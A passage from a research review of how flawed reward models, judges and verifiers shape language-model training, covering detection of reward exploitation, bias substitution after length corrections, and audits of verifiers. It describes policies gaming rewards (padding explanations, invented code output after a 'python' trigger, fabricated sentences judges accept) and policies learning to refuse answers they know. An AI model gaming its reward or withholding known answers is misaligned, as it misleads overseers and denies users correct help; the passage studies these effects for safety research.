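The lexical feature reached 20 percent prevalence sooner with a larger bonus. For format, the onset moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus rose from 0.3 to 1.0, even though prevalence followed almost the same course. The way onset is defined may explain the shift. If the thresholds stayed the same, a reward gap of 0.1 would require the feature in a third of responses at a bonus of 0.3 but only a tenth at 1.0.

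### Finding the onset from training logs

Developers don't have a separate clean score, so Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that detects exploitation without one. It reads the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores from a run, and compares early steps with late ones to narrow down when a suspicious behavior began. The best version's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged a sample of steps one at a time, found nothing in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

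Moya and colleagues prove that wrongly passed responses can't be identified from the training record alone. The prompts, outputs, scores and updates would be the same whichever passing responses were truly correct, so no procedure could determine which were correct from that record alone. The agent succeeds because its language model supplies outside knowledge, for example that a closing line of self-praise adds nothing to a medical answer. It would not have this advantage with an error that its model can't recognize.

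### Correcting one bias while others remain

CHERRL adds one bias per run, but a developer who removes a bias from a real judge leaves many others in place. Developers usually target length, since Singhal and colleagues documented its growth in early RLHF in 2023. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives a proof and several experiments to support its warning that such a correction can move the bias onto another feature without an audit detecting it.

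The proof's set-up is simple enough to work through. Describe each response by its length, confidence and correctness, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. True quality is correctness alone, but the judge's score is the sum of all three. The correction subtracts length. With normal distributions, the weak-pressure rule holds at any β: a feature's average moves by β times its covariance with the score. Removing length from the score therefore changes the average of any other feature by

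−β × its correlation with length among the starting policy's responses.

Suppose one starting policy's longer responses tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and slightly more correct (+0.1). At β = 2, the correction raises average confidence by 1 and lowers quality by 0.2, compared with training on the uncorrected judge. If another policy's longer responses tend to be less correct (−0.5) and no more or less confident, the same correction raises quality by 1 and does not change confidence. An audit on a separate set of responses gives the same result in both cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response, because neither policy wrote those responses.

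The theorem applies only when the audit responses come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, the developer can reweight them to estimate the outcome of training, although the estimate is poor when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produced. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the best policy for its penalty, and it shows only that misleading cases exist, not that they are common. In the paper, redirection means any change in another irrelevant feature, whether up or down. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the other feature falls, so the theorem is better evidence that audits miss side effects than that pressure moves from one bias to the next.

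A companion theorem states that measuring quality and the other irrelevant features on the trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the developer still has to measure true quality, which was the original difficulty.

In a real training test, *Reward Bias Substitution* used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with rewards from an open Skywork reward model. It applied a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

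| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Under the strongest penalty, the policy became more confident and gave many more wrong answers to TriviaQA's open factual questions, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. The runs without a penalty show that the penalty caused the damage, but not that it did so through a bias toward confidence. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the reward model favored confidence in these responses. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. Training without the penalty had lengthened responses by just 12 tokens, and the strongest penalty made them 22 tokens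 shorter than the starting model's, so overcorrection could explain much of the loss.

The same reward model had other biases that a policy could exploit. An audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, which the paper cites, tested 17 attributes and found 10 that the reward model favored but a stronger judge disfavored. They included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

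In a further experiment, the researchers applied two published length corrections to five reward models and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. One correction fits a curve of score against length across responses to many prompts, then subtracts it from the scores. On the chat prompts of AlpacaEval, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the whole pool. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the responses that best-of-n compares, the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with one of the reward models, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

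The other correction estimates the effect of length from long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes the matching direction from the reward model's internal activations. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval, and the chosen responses improved for four of them. (Some of its developers also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*.) Neither test measured whether confidence or any other bias had grown. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with measurements of both quality and a stated set of other biases after optimization.

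## A judge's doubt about twelve answers becomes a rule

CHERRL's detector rewarded one feature wherever it appeared. Real judges also make errors about a single answer or a single topic, and a policy may or may not carry these errors over to prompts it never trained on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which errors carry over. In 814 training runs, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know".

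### Why the judge had to be strict

The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of acceptance is above one half. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions using GRPO with eight samples per question and a KL penalty, then tested it on about 750 others.

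The main judges, open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, saw the question and the answer but no reference answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. Yue and Vance drew one of the three question sets from PopQA, taking the 1,500 questions about the best-known subjects. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 80 percent of the untrained Llama's PopQA answers, including about half of the wrong ones, so even a bad guess earned about as much reward as "I don't know". After training, Llama abstained on 1 percent of new questions and gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 when it trained on the answer key.

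Yue and Vance raised the credit for "I don't know" to 0.85 and removed the division step in GRPO that would have cancelled the increase, but this didn't solve the problem. The Qwen policy trained with the lenient Qwen3.5 judge still abstained half as often as one trained on the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers.

They therefore raised the judges' thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. For the Qwen3.5 judge and Llama, this required a threshold of 0.98. At that threshold, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96 percent chance of being correct.

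A judge this strict has to reject many right answers. About 83 percent of Llama's answers were right, but the judge accepted only 37 percent of all the answers. Even if every answer it accepted was right, it had to reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or 55 percent, of the right ones, and its biases affected which ones it rejected.

### Eleven rejections and 187 capitals

Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly before training, and the strict Qwen3.5 judge rejected eleven of those answers.

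Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. The untrained Llama gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. The trained policy refused to answer for 98 percent of those 187 and 1 percent of the 65. For the Roman Empire, all 32 of Llama's sampled answers were "Rome" before training, and all six runs produced "I don't know" afterward.

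GRPO's normalization makes this easy to learn. If seven of eight samples say "Rome" and the judge rejects them, the single "I don't know" gets an advantage of +2.65. If the judge accepts "Rome", the "I don't know" gets −2.65.

Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When the researchers graded with the answer key but randomly rejected correct answers until the policies abstained equally often, Llama still lost about half of the former-state capitals and Qwen about a fifth. The models were less sure of these answers to begin with.

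To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance built a grader that needed no judge during training. It copied the Qwen3.5 judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve. Llama refused 5 percent of the unseen former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve (0, 1 and 13 percent in three runs), and 90 percent when the grader rejected them all (79, 93 and 100 percent). Each question came up about five times, so the twelve accounted for roughly 490 of the 30,720 answers sampled in a run.

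A stricter version copied the rejections of a Mistral judge and varied how many of the twelve it rejected.

| Rejected of the twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each cell had only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections came out at 9 and 54 percent. But in both models, every run with all twelve answers rejected lost more than every run with none rejected.

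Results with live judges at the lenient setting were less regular. The Qwen3.5 judge rejected six of the twelve answers and caused Llama to lose 42 percent of the category on average, but losses in single runs ranged from 10 to 68 percent. The Mistral and OLMo judges each rejected five, yet Llama lost 38 percent with one and 7 percent with the other. At this setting, the number of rejections is therefore a useful sign of risk but predicts the size of the loss poorly.

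### A policy more extreme than its judge

At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. The policy trained with this judge refused 89 percent of the former-state questions and 5 percent of the present-day ones. Across the four judges tested at this setting, Llama refused to give 62 to 95 percent of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, and Qwen refused to give 31 to 58 percent.

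The reward largely explains how a difference in the judge's acceptance rates becomes a rule in the policy. Suppose the policy can recognize a question about a former state but can't predict which answers the judge would accept. If the judge accepts 16 percent of them, answering yields an average reward of 0.16 and refusing yields 0.5, so the best policy refuses all of these questions. If the judge accepts 54 percent of answers about present-day states, answering yields 0.54 on average, so the best policy answers all of those questions.

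This can't be the whole explanation, since rejecting four of the twelve was enough to make Llama refuse 85 percent of the category. In that test, the grader also rejected many right answers on other topics, which may have left Llama close to refusing already. Yue and Vance tested an expected-reward rule, but it didn't explain the differences between judges.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the KL penalty may not prevent such a drift. If a is the probability that the policy answers and v is the log-odds of answering, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty with respect to v both contain the factor a(1 − a). This factor shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.01 as a falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, so the penalty weakens when it is needed to restore answering.

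Che and colleagues prove that the policy can drift toward refusing everything if answering every question earns less than refusing every question. A judge that accepts 35 percent of answers meets this condition. The proof covers a simplified policy, not a full language model, but they also saw a model with 1.5 billion parameters that, within ten training steps, stopped answering questions it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) describes how such a policy gets stuck when every sample in a group is a refusal, because the rewards are then identical and learning stops.

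An answer key can cause the same collapse. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the key rejected 37 to 39 percent of the right answers because their wording didn't match. These rejections occurred across all kinds of questions, and four of the six Qwen runs ended up refusing every question.

Wrongly rejecting answers does less harm when a model earns nothing by refusing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and training was slower but still worked. Yue and Vance's policies, by contrast, had no other way to phrase "Rome" that the judge would accept, and they could earn half a point by refusing.

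### Which errors reach new prompts

Yue and Vance compared how much various errors affect new questions with how much they affect training questions. In the table, 0 means that an error affects only the training questions, and 1 means that it affects new questions just as much.

| Error | Carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted by an arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
| Right answers rejected on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
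| Wrong answers that one judge accepts | 0.09 |
| Right answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Wrong answers accepted because they are long | 0.67 |
| Right answers mostly rejected on eight question types | 0.77–0.87 |

The arbitrary rule used a hash function to choose a fixed 35 percent of wrong question–answer pairs to accept. On the training questions, the grader ended up accepting 83 to 85 percent of the policies' wrong answers. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36 percent, the rate expected by chance. The policies had memorized which wrong answers were accepted for each training question, and nothing in a new question indicated which ones the grader would accept. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama models, which received high rewards when trained on corrupted answer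 keys but did worse on new problems.

The form of an answer doesn't depend on the question, so a judge's errors about form carry over easily to new questions. A grader that accepted long wrong answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. This can help, as when the OLMo judge led Llama to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences. About a third of the answers that had been wrong became right, compared with 12 percent after training on the answer key. At the other extreme, a small Granite model trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with a single invented sentence that its judge accepted.

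The effect depends on whether the policy can recognize the pattern in the question or in its own answer. A direct test found no clear difference in transfer between wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers. Safety training seems to produce a similar effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refused harmless requests that resembled the incidental wording of harmful training examples.

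A judge's correct knowledge of single answers hardly carries over to the trained policy either. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where the answers agree least, abstaining as often as the trained policy does. Policies trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on a 100-point scale, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one new answer in a hundred.

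Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that training barely improved the choice of what to refuse. The untrained model had got 84.3 percent of the questions their trained models refused wrong. When the untrained model's answers were instead filtered by how much its samples disagreed, 84.6 percent of the rejected answers were wrong. But their training improved the answers themselves more, with a net gain of about five correct answers per 100 answered.

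### Why the usual checks miss the loss

At the strictest setting, the judges' policies withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions. With random rejections and the same abstention rate, policies withheld 26.6. The judges changed which answers the policies withheld but not how many, so accuracy and abstention rates looked normal.

An ordinary test set also contains too few examples of the lost category to make the loss visible. Among the 750 new PopQA questions, Llama could correctly answer only 11 about former-state capitals. Refusing all 11 loses half a point on each, which lowers the overall score by 0.7 points on the 100-point scale. In the test with the twelve hand-set verdicts, overall abstention was slightly lower when the category was lost (6 percent, compared with 8).

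A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss. At the strictest setting, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the Llama and Qwen policies refused 95 and 85 percent of the category, respectively. The judges often rejected the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also did 76 to 88 percent of the time.

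In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, those ten judges provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent ones. A vote can also fail in the other direction, by accepting plausible wrong answers.

Voting separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single judge did, so a developer could use a looser threshold. One looser vote rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

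The Llama policies trained with the strict Qwen3.5 judge still contained most of the answers they refused to give. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" during generation, these policies gave the right capital for 94 percent of the former states they had refused to answer about. By contrast, the Qwen runs on NQ-open that had collapsed into refusing everything were right on only 4 percent of questions when forced to answer, compared with 26 percent for the untrained model.

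### A second category, and where the evidence stops

The judges had also rejected 62 percent of the training answers to "In what country is X?" that Llama was sure of and got right. Yue and Vance tested the saved policies on 2,569 fresh PopQA questions, mostly about much more obscure subjects. Among them were 85 "In what country is X?" questions that Llama had reliably answered before training. Policies trained with the strict judges refused 83 percent of these, compared with 42 percent after equally strict random rejections and 3 percent after training on the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52, 27 and 4 percent. At the lenient setting, Llama no longer refused more often than it did after random rejections.

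In an earlier test, policies trained with the strict Qwen3.5 judge refused to name most capitals of little-known present-day places, not just those of former states, so the rule was closer to "refuse unless this is a familiar country".

These results come from short factual questions, fairly small models and a reward that gives credit for abstaining. Three smaller models showed the same effect more weakly. Yue and Vance also tried to test for it in open-ended requests, but couldn't because the judges' rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in any category.

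### Training on the model's own vote

Since a grader's knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried a grader with none. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 matched, they used that answer as the key for the question. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

Averaged over both models and three datasets, this method scored 0.2 points below training on the real answer key, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The policies refused 11 percent (Llama) and 9 percent (Qwen) of the former-state capitals they knew. Under a stricter vote, which required all 32 samples to agree, these refusals rose to 59 and 24 percent.

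The method fails when a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. For Qwen on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right 47 percent of the time, and training on the vote scored 3.4 points below training on the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers closed the gap, but a developer needs some labeled questions to find the right cutoff. Where a more knowledgeable judge was available, it worked better than the vote. Training with Sonnet as the judge scored 2.0 points higher on average than training on the model's own vote, and the resulting policies still gave every capital they had answered correctly before.

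## Seven flawed verifiers audited before training

Yue and Vance found the missing capitals only after training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied how far a developer can detect such problems beforehand by testing the judge alone. They measured the errors of seven flawed verifiers on fixed texts, trained a policy against each one, and compared the errors with the resulting damage.

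### Explanations that a program can grade

The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control gate, an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks requests, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the target domain and the number of earlier violations. The features combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute the gate's decision for each one.

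The program can therefore work out which features matter to a decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature makes it insufficient. If a gate blocks every intern who emails a public domain, the role and the domain may form a minimal sufficient reason, and the user's login method is then irrelevant.

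The policy reads the request, the rules and the decision, then writes two to four sentences of explanation. Another program lists the features that the text cites, and the true reward follows from two fractions:

precision P = share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason

recall R = largest share of any one minimal reason that the text cites

true reward = 2PR / (P + R), less penalties for excess length or a wrong decision.

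Suppose three features make up the only minimal reason and a text cites those three and five others. Precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the reward is 0.55. The reward is exact only if the program has read the citations correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues compared the program's readings with a language model's, but not with human readings.

### Selection error and the sign of the gap

For the audit, the team wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 requests. One kind cites a minimal reason, another cites half of that reason, a padded kind cites all ten features, and a bare kind gives only the decision. Of the remaining two, one states the wrong decision and the other cites only irrelevant features.

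Selection error is the probability that a verifier, given two texts with different true rewards, scores the worse one higher. Tied scores count as half an error. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. A verifier is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

The team audited most of the verifiers on a single gate, then all of them on the family of gates used in training. The signed gaps below come from the second audit.

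| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error, one gate | Selection error, training gates | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards any sufficient set, however padded | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature's citation with this probability | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 |
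| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 |
| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 |
| Coarse | Confuses features within a group | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 |
| Stale | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 |
| Language-model judge | Claude Haiku lists the citations | – | 0.090 | −0.067 |

The outcome-only verifier's selection error of about one half comes mostly from ties, because good and bad explanations usually state the same correct decision. A verifier that ranked texts at random would have the same selection error, but it would produce training updates in random directions, whereas ties produce no update.

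The stale verifier shows that a wrong model of the task may have little effect on rankings. Removing its most important rule changed the decision on 10.1 percent of all requests, but its selection error was only 0.042, about the same as with 5 percent noise.

### What the policies learned

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which the team first fine-tuned on example explanations. Training ran for 150 steps, with eight explanations per step compared with each other as in GRPO. The test set was 96 requests from four gates the policy had never trained on. The policy's true reward on these requests was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

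| Training verifier | True reward after 150 steps | Steps without an update | Features cited at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 3.9, 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 7.5, 8.6 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 75 | 7.4 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 137 | 4.6 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.821 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 | 4.3, 4.5 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.641 | 0 | 4.5 |
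| Coarse | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 4.2, 5.4 |
| Stale | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | 3.3, 4.5 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 | 4.2 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations with features that didn't matter. In the first run, the verifier's average score on the test requests ended at 0.940, while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in the run cited eight features when only three mattered. The verifier gave it 1.00, but its true reward was 0.55. The explanations' word counts fell slightly, so a developer watching only length would have missed the padding.

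Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward after exact training minus the true reward after training on the flawed verifier. Exact training reached an average true reward of 0.871, so the damage in this run was 0.204. About two thirds of the damage (0.140) was missed improvement, and the rest (0.064) was a decline in true reward.

Under the outcome-only verifier, nearly all the damage was missed improvement. The policy already stated the right decision almost every time, so all eight explanations in a group got the same score and 137 of the 150 steps changed nothing. The paper calls this starvation. True reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of where it started.

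Noise weakened the training signal but did not remove it. A relevant feature that the text cites is still more likely to count as cited than one it leaves out, so on average the noisy score favors the same explanations as the exact one. At 5 percent noise, the result was close to that of exact training, but at 15 and 30 percent the policy ended below its starting point. The likely cause is that the run contained only 1,200 explanations, too few for random errors to average out.

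An earlier training recipe did much worse with 15 percent noise, ending at 0.083. It used a higher learning rate, groups of four and no limit on the size of an update. Training with an exact verifier also collapsed in one run with that recipe, so verifier noise was not the only cause.

The coarse and stale verifiers did little harm because they mostly kept the response-level ranking. The stale verifier's scores were far below the truth (0.619 and 0.458 late in training), but a shift that affects every response equally cancels within the group. The second coarse run was a partial exception, since its damage of 0.065 exceeded the 0.05 limit the team had set for a harmless result.

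### A judge that looked optimistic

At the start of training, the language-model judge gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, when the true reward was 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit the judge. The audit found a low selection error and a slightly negative gap, which suggested that it would not. The policy finished at 0.865, the same as with exact training.

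The judge thus scored the policy's own explanations too high and the audit's texts too low. The sign of the gap depends on both the verifier and the texts, and here the sign found in the audit was a poor guide to the policy's own texts and mattered less than the ranking.

This is one run with a narrowly defined judge. Claude Haiku only listed the features each explanation cited, and the exact formula turned the list into a score. A judge that rates the quality of explanations directly can go wrong in many more ways.

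### From audit to damage

The results fit a simple formula:

damage ≈ b × s × u,

where s is the selection error on the training gates and u is the share of steps that produced an update. The constant b is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only run the formula gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.158, because it assumes that steps without an update do no damage.

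Optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones per unit of selection error that reached the updates (95 percent interval, 1.7 to 7.3). The paper's explanation is that an optimistic verifier gives too much reward to some bad behavior that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one gives too little to good behavior and wastes part of the signal.

The formula's predictive power is less well supported than it looks, because the team audited the training gates after these runs had finished. The values of u also come from the complete runs, although the paper suggests that a short pilot would be enough to estimate them.

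The optimistic and pessimistic verifiers also differed in the kind of errors they made. All the optimistic verifiers had systematic flaws, while four of the seven pessimistic runs used random noise and the other three used verifiers that barely changed the ranking. No run tested a pessimistic verifier that made large, systematic ranking errors, so part of the 2.3 may reflect the difference between systematic and random errors.

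Yue and Vance's strict judges were pessimistic in this way, and they did serious harm because the policy could earn half a point by refusing to answer. The paper's advice to prefer pessimistic verifiers when forced to choose should therefore apply only when the policy has no easy way to earn reward without giving a good answer.

### What replicated and what didn't

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in PyTorch and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, varying the model, the initial fine-tuning and the numerical precision. They committed to predictions before each set of runs.

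The new runs produced the same kinds of outcome. Sufficiency training did damage in all ten, by more than two standard errors in seven, and always increased the number of features cited. The recall-only verifier did the most damage, at 0.122. In the closest match to the original set-up, the coarse and stale verifiers again did almost no damage. Optimistic verifiers were again worse per unit of selection error, by a factor of 3.2, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so this supports the direction of the effect and leaves its size very uncertain.

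The amount of damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The original formula predicted damage of 0.311 for one new run, but the actual damage was 0.084. Adapter size (the number of weights being trained) and numerical precision did not explain the difference. In the two closest matches to the original runs, about half of the shortfall arose because exact training reached only about 0.80 instead of 0.87, which left less improvement to miss. The other half came from a smaller decline under the sufficiency verifier.

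A weak policy may also be unable to exploit a flaw. With Phi-3.5-mini, more initial fine-tuning raised the score after exact training from 0.672 to 0.764. The damage from the sufficiency verifier rose from 0.017, which was within error, to 0.087, even though the audit was the same in both cases.

The team also converted 14 public access-control policies into gates. The audit gave similar results on them, with a selection error of 0.488 for the outcome-only verifier and 0.165 for sufficiency. But the reasons were only one or two features long and the untrained model already scored 0.759, so most groups had no differences to learn from, and no verifier did measurable damage.

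A model trained on the original gates with the sufficiency verifier kept padding its explanations of these public policies. It still had the highest average score of the six models, 0.779, because padding lowers this score less when it raises recall enough. The intervals overlapped, so ranking first means little, but the average did not reveal the padding.

### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues, who trained models to answer in Chinese by rejecting English answers, tested other verifier errors on the same arithmetic problems. Some errors were random, depending only on whether an answer was right, and others were systematic. The table shows the percentage of new problems each trained model solved.

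| Error in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
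| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two trigger words led to different results because each elicits different habits from the model. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic, although it stops improving once nearly everything it writes earns full reward. With "python", the models learned to write code they couldn't run and make up its output.

The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers did far less harm than the one that accepted only wrong answers containing "python", which were few at first. In another test, the researchers restricted the verifier that accepted near misses to those on one side of the correct answer. It then made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models trained with it did worse.

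The audit that *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* presents as a positive answer to this negative result is only a partial answer. Suppose each pair has one right and one wrong answer. A verifier that accepts a random half of the wrong answers ties on half the pairs, so its selection error is 0.25. A verifier that accepts any answer containing "python" ties only when the wrong answer contains that word. If 4 percent of wrong answers do, its selection error is 0.02. On ordinary outputs, the more harmful verifier would therefore have about one-twelfth the selection error of the other. The audit would expose the flaw only if it included enough texts containing "python". The access-control audit did include padded texts, and its policies learned to pad.

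The outcome also depends on the policy and on how consistently the verifier accepts "python" answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the same verifier did not harm it. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it.

### Why random noise can be tolerable

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with the share of passed tests as the reward. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a prompt's whole group of responses with probability p, drawing anew each time the prompt came up. A reversal changes each reward r to 1 − r, which flips the sign of every advantage in the group. The average advantage is then

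(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

At p = 0.2, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60 percent of its strength. Late in training, the average reward on the true tests was within one point of the clean runs' 0.890 at every noise rate up to 20 percent, although the intervals allow a loss of almost 3 points at 20 percent. The reward was 2 points below the clean runs at 30 percent noise, and the loss grew sharply at 40 percent.

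The structure of random noise also matters. Reversing single responses or single test results at a 10 percent rate lowered the best reward from 0.900 to 0.864 and 0.854, respectively, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 0.891. Errors in single responses can change the order within a group by mixing good and bad responses, but reversing a whole group never mixes them.

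This agrees with the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which describes the effect of random errors using J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. While J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't reverse it. When errors are systematic, however, a policy can change J. In the arithmetic experiment with near misses, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so J had fallen close to zero.

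The 15 percent noise in the access-control experiment is also much heavier than Plesner's 15 percent, because it applies to each of ten features. The chance that an explanation contains at least one misreading is therefore 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. Plesner's runs were larger too, with about 200,000 programs by the last shared checkpoint, so random errors had far more opportunity to average out.

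Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass, the policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 0.487 to 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90 percent of passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. These are single runs and don't show which errors the policy exploited.

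The three papers are compatible. Plesner's noise is random and can't be exploited, but the policy can learn to use the trigger words and the padding. When it does, a low error rate gives little protection. Real verifiers often make systematic errors. *Where the Verifier Fails*, a 2026 audit of mathematics verifiers, found that a trailing period or a new line accounted for most of the errors, which an overall error rate would not show.

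### Texts the audit never contained

An audit can measure how a verifier ranks the texts it is given, but the choice of texts can change the sign of the average gap between the verifier's score and the true reward. Suppose the recall-only verifier is scoring texts where four of the ten features make up the reason. A padded text has a true reward of 0.57 and a recall of 1, a gap of +0.43. A text citing two of the four has a true reward of 0.67 and a recall of 0.5, a gap of −0.17. The two scores should agree on the other four kinds of text, which gives an average gap of about +0.04, close to the measured +0.052. Without the padded texts, the average would be negative, and the audit would have classed this verifier as pessimistic, although it did the most damage in the replication.

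Sampling texts from the policy avoids relying on the auditor's imagination, but the sample can be too small. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 Python tasks whose original tests sometimes pass wrong programs. Before training, he drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed a much larger set of tests. This share predicted well which tasks would later reward programs that failed the larger set (rank correlation 0.80). But in each of the three model families, there was one task where the audit found no such failures, yet more than half of the rewards during training went to programs that failed the larger set. On each of these tasks, at most four sampled programs had passed the original tests, and even zero failures in four is consistent with a true failure rate of 60 percent.

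The audit did not predict damage. The main model, trained on the original tests, finished only 0.20 points behind one trained on the larger test set, and the share of rewards going to programs that failed the larger set did not grow over 400 steps. The wrong programs had little in common, and even on the task that produced the most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests, though the main model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

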